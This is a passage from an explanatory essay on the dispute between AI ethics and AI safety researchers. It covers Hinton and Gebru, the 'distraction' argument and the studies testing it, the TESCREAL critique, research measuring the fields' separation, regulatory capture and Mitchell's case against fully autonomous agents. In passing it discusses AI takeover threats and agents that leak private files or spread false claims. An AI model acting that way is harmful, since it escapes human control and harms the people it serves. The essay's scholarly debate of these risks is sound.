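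Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had not commented on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He said people urgently needed to confront bias and discrimination, but he still considered the replacement of humans by a superior intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity".

Part of the quarrel was over the word "existential". Hinton used it for threats to the existence of the human species. Whittaker answered that present harms could be existential for the people who suffered them, and that Hinton really meant "Those aren't existential to me". She said millions of dollars protected him from the harms that fell on Black people, disabled people or precarious workers. That protection may explain why someone notices one danger before another, but it has no bearing on how likely an AI takeover is. On that question, Whittaker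 argued that large models show no spark of consciousness and that people can unplug the servers. Hinton was worried about intelligence and control, which a machine might have without being conscious.

Her point about silence was stronger. She argued that warnings work only if the people who give them are safe, so a senior colleague who says nothing when a company forces critics out is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. An employee who discovers that a system is escaping human control needs the same protection as one who discovers that it discriminates, so her argument gave AI ethics and AI safety a good reason to campaign together for whistleblowers.

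In public, though, the exchange set them further apart. Gebru's essay had connected its subject to AI safety through a long chain of funders, labs and competing models. Hinton's connection was direct, because he had been a leading researcher at Google when it fired the two women and was now the most famous person warning of an AI takeover. He had not defended them, and on television he now ranked their concerns below his own. Anyone who saw AI safety as a cause for powerful men who overlooked women's warnings could point to him as a clear example.

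The grievance was still about Hinton's conduct inside Google. He had not spoken for AI safety in 2020, so his silence then is little evidence about the researchers who did. The affair had given journalists a short story to tell about the split and had probably added some bitterness, but the disagreement over what mattered most was the same one that Prunkl and Whittlestone had described before Gebru left Google.

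### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

On 30 May 2023 a one-sentence statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics were suspicious that people building the technology were now warning the world about it. In June Gebru told a human rights conference that the alarm was a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, and a Nature editorial urged readers to stop talking about doomsday and address today's risks.

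Some people tried to avoid the choice. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, signed a new statement on AI harms, along with Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. According to VentureBeat, Nelson also cited a working group she belonged to, which held that both present harms and uncertain future hazards deserved urgent attention.

The distraction argument was by then common in newspapers and on social media, usually in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote it out in full:

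1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Tech executives dominate the debate on AI policy and argue for self-regulation. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Politicians concentrate their proposals on systems that do not yet exist.
2. If talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.
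3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so for each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained this more simply than fear of extinction did. Tech executives were prominent, but executives have long been prominent in policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. They found little evidence that companies consistently steered the discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive had publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety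 risks to regulators.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on politicians was more direct. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The researchers also argued that attention is not always fixed, since worry about one danger of a technology can raise interest in its others. They accepted that there were some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They concluded that the claims behind the argument were "largely unsupported".

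This is a fair verdict on the argument as Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it, although one of them worked at the Future of Life Institute. But finding no evidence that existential risk drove policy does not show that it had no influence, and a few American laws are a small sample. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 did concentrate on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues considered this natural for an international meeting, just as habitat loss gets little attention at a climate summit. Their four effects also leave out research funding, the main subject of Gebru's 2022 essay.

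The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause dangers such as extinction, bias and job losses, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

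The doomsday headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

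One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many comparisons, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment did not replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi therefore wrote that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title makes.

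Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the months of coverage in 2023. And participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

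The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk and signed the pause letter, had answered the Nature editorial without any such data. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he asked why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. His main point, taken from risk management, was that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reply to critics who dismiss extinction merely as unlikely, but it is less useful against Bender or Whittaker, who saw no good reason to think that language models would lead to such a disaster at all. If they were right, even a little money spent on preventing one was wasted, but if Hinton was right, the complaint about distraction itself drew attention from the larger danger.

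Gebru's version of the argument is hardest to test when it comes to money. Foundations kept funding AI ethics after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR another $1.1 million that August. But a grant like that cannot show how much AI ethics would have received if the risk of extinction had stayed out of the news, or how many young researchers chose AI safety because it had more to offer them.

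## The TESCREAL argument and the split up to December 2026

Gebru's 2022 essay traced the funding behind AI safety. In April 2024, she and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, examined the funders' beliefs in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper in the journal First Monday about what drives the race to build AGI. The acronym was already in use by 2023, when *Views on AI aren't binary*, a survey of what each community held against the other, listed it among the objections to AI safety. Another was the charge that wealthy people worry about extinction because no other harm from AI is likely to reach them.

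### Seven ideologies and one ancestor

TESCREAL stands for seven sets of ideas, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes with references to the paper:

- Transhumanists think people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropians, a libertarian branch that organised in the late 1980s, want intelligence and order to expand without limit.
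- Singularitarians expect AI that improves itself to overtake people and change history abruptly.
- Cosmists imagine humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong to train their reasoning, and many concluded that AI mattered most.
- Effective altruists began with global poverty and later took up the far future.
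- Longtermists made that concern for the far future into a moral system.

Gebru and Torres trace all seven back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for breeding better people, and California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism under that name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to promise improvement within a single generation. Its supporters deny any link to the old prejudices. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary that shares the paper's title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres doubt this. They point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ, and to messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Gebru and Torres see AGI as another form of the same ambition, an attempt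 to build a superior being.

They next trace people and money. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Five years later he estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, a number that became a foundation of longtermism. If it is right, cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in 10²⁴ would save an expected 10³⁴ future lives, far more than anyone could save today. Some of the people and organisations most worried about AGI also helped fund the companies trying to build it. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, and Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's investment in DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million.

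Gebru and Torres then argue that the word "safety" helps those companies attract money for building AGI, on the reasoning that careful people should build it first, and shifts scrutiny from what the companies are doing to a hypothetical apocalypse. One of their examples is Max Tegmark, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that these would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. Another is the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters.

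The final step of the argument is about engineering and does not depend on this history. If a company builds a program to detect a crop disease, it can specify which plants the program must handle and how many mistakes are tolerable, and then test it. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do any task under any circumstances. The people trying to build AGI also disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the researchers who popularised the term wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that engineers should return to well-defined tools. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, also recommends that researchers set more specific goals, and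 bases this on what makes good science.

Developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. But passing these tests shows only that the system lacks those dangers under the conditions tested. Many AI safety researchers would agree. Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" arise because people cannot check everything a system does or foresee every setting where it will operate.

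### Objections and replies

The ancestry of a view does not show that it is false. Galton also developed statistical regression, which people still use despite his politics. Gebru and Torres answer that the prejudice survived along with the ideas. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, claims that racism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". This claim about living people needs separate evidence. Old emails and quotations from prominent figures show that some people held such views, but not how common the views are now. The line of descent is also much clearer for transhumanism, through Huxley, than for a movement that started with global poverty.

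James Hughes, a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, attacked the acronym in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were responding to earlier versions of the argument. They think the label treats a complicated set of traditions as a single thing and encourages lazy scholarship. They also think the futurist philosophies have real flaws, which a left-wing futurism could correct, and they were still arguing for one on the podcast Bungacast in 2025.

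"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for ties that people made openly. Globaia lists Bostrom under four of the seven ideologies and Yudkowsky under three. Gebru and Torres say that many people who work on AGI do not share these beliefs, and they limit their claim to the ideas that drive the race to build it. But that limit makes the claim harder to test, because a company can pursue AGI for money whatever its early funders believed about posthumans.

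*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, is the most useful reply. Brennan grants that the concept helps explain what people who disagree about AI have in common. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant.

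Brennan objects to treating everyone who accepts one of the ideas as a believer in the rest. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. According to Brennan, the real disagreement is a factual one about whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years. People who think it might worry about AI, and the others worry more about climate change. This seems right about the fear of extinction, since the danger to the eight billion people now alive is enough to make it urgent, without counting 10⁵⁸ digital people. However, Brennan wrote mostly about Torres, who had published far more on the subject, and does not address the engineering argument.

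A related objection is that fearing AGI is different from wanting to build it. Torres answered this in an article about effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Torres wrote that their vision of the future and that of effective altruists are "more or less identical". Gebru was blunter in a November 2026 interview with the journalist Gil Duran, published as *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She said the coded message of warnings about AGI was that AI would bring utopia if "the good guys" controlled it and an apocalypse if they did not.

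That fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders warned about powerful AI and then built it, but not people who want nobody to build it. Yudkowsky is now one of those people, although his institute's donors and conferences helped DeepMind get started. By Brennan's account, so is Torres, who supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Torres and Yudkowsky, one of the main targets of Torres's criticism, therefore want nearly the same thing on this question, for different reasons.

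### Measuring the divide

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the communities were. They collected more than 100,000 papers published at twelve conferences since 2020, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard papers about other subjects. They then looked at who had co-written the remaining 6,442 papers.

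Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Of the pairs they picked with one author from each side, 16.9% were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the community labels at random. They concluded that the split is a "structural reality" and that the links between the two sides depend on a few well-connected authors.

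The evidence for separation is real but weaker than the 83.1% figure makes it look. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists and counted as mixed. Someone who had written only safety papers could not share a paper with someone who had written only ethics papers, because the shared paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Every collaboration between the two fields therefore includes at least one mixed author, and the result depends on which side the study assigns that author to.

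The labels also depend on vocabulary. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, though both can refer to finding out why a system produced an answer. Roytburg and Miller found that only 15% of pairs within AI ethics were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% within AI safety. Even pairs across the divide were connected more often than pairs within AI ethics. AI ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to everyone, including one another, while AI safety researchers form the tighter group.

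The study cannot show what the affair changed, because its data begin in 2020, the year Gebru left Google, and there is no earlier period to compare. It also doesn't compare the two fields with other pairs of neighbouring fields, which might be just as separate without any quarrel.

In *Whose Safety?*, a larger study from November 2026, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva and Oduro build on the TESCREAL paper and conclude that AI safety leaves racism out because of its intellectual roots.

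Part of that result comes from their method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and they defined AI ethics to include research on discrimination and AI safety as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about racist software would usually count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. The growth of AI safety is much harder to attribute to the method. It is relevant to Gebru's old complaint about funding, although a larger share for one field does not prove that it took anything from the other.

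In a single sentence, Silva and Oduro also mention that Google fired Gebru over her paper and quote what Hinton told Rolling Stone about bias and superhuman AI. Six years after the firing, they treat Google's decision and Hinton's opinion as parts of one story about AI safety.

### Regulatory capture

On 30 September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The Swedish prize is often called the "alternative Nobel". According to the Associated Press's *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026), the prize's foundation chose her and three other winners from 200 nominations.

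The award came in the same month that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk. On 29 September Amodei, Musk and other executives signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with President Trump at the White House. Two days later Gebru told the programme Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping the rules intended to restrain them. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports Gebru's argument that the executives advertised their products as superintelligent and lobbied for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

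The White House commitments gave her some grounds because they were voluntary, as was the government's separate procedure for reviewing new models. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that officials might get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, but that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell how strict it was.

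Her description suits Amodei less well. In July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he had asked for "mandatory safety testing", while Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body overseen by the federal government. In November Amodei went further, proposing that the government be able to block risky training. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, called this plan regulatory capture too, Axios reported in December. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Semafor, and Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the charge in August.

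Gebru and Sacks used the same words for nearly opposite complaints. Gebru thought the companies wanted weak rules so that they could escape responsibility, while Sacks thought Anthropic wanted strict rules that would burden its competitors. Both suspected that fear of AI was a sales technique, but if Sacks prevailed, the companies would face less of the regulation that Gebru wants. A proposal that serves a company's interests can still be good. To judge it, people need to know who would write the tests, who would see the results and whether the company would remain liable for harm.

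### What the machines can do now

The charge of hype depends partly on what AI systems can do. Gebru told Duran that she had to keep explaining to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has made a similar case about money, citing an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

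Recent results in mathematics are a serious problem for part of this case. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A December analysis on LessWrong counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof step by step, so its correctness does not depend on readers seeing meaning that isn't in the text, the danger Bender and colleagues had described.

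Anyone who took "stochastic parrot" to mean that language models could only rearrange familiar phrases was wrong, at least about today's systems. It is also no longer reasonable to dismiss all talk of superhuman ability as marketing. These systems are weaker evidence against the 2021 argument about meaning, because it concerned models trained only to predict text, and developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct. A proof produced by such a system cannot settle whether the system understands it.

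Most of the critics' other claims do not depend on whether AI can prove theorems. They concern what companies pay data labellers, whose work they take, how much electricity they use and who controls the resulting systems. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

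The engineering argument has become more pressing. Axios reported that OpenAI's Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A general-purpose system had acquired a dangerous skill, much as one would expect if nobody defines in advance what a system is for. Gebru and Torres can cite this as a reason not to build such systems, and AI safety researchers as a reason to take loss of control seriously. It does not prove that an AI would try to take over, but it rebuts the claim that the systems are too crude to be dangerous.

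### Mitchell's course

Margaret Mitchell reached some of the same conclusions without a theory about other people's ideology. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published the paper "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed". An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or running programs, to reach a goal. The paper ranked systems by how much control a person gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is one that writes and runs its own code without human approval.

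They argued that the risk to people rises with each level. For instance, an agent with access to someone's files can leak private information, and one that can also send messages can spread a false claim before anyone notices. They accepted that more limited agents could be useful, but wanted people to still be able to step in.

The paper's concerns with privacy, fairness and truthfulness belong to AI ethics, but keeping control of autonomous systems is also a central aim of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes both "loss of control" and "agentic AI". Mitchell had objected to the pause letter's priorities in 2023, and her argument does not depend on superintelligence or a view about the far future. People can therefore support the same limit on AI systems even if they disagree about which disaster it would prevent.

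Gebru's main demand has changed little since she left Google. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview (Satyanarayana, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said scientific incentives should be separate from corporations and the military. The story of her exit has become simpler. In August, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduced her as someone Google fired for writing a paper and did not mention the ultimatum, the email to colleagues or the dispute over whether she resigned. Her own account, a memoir also called *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027.
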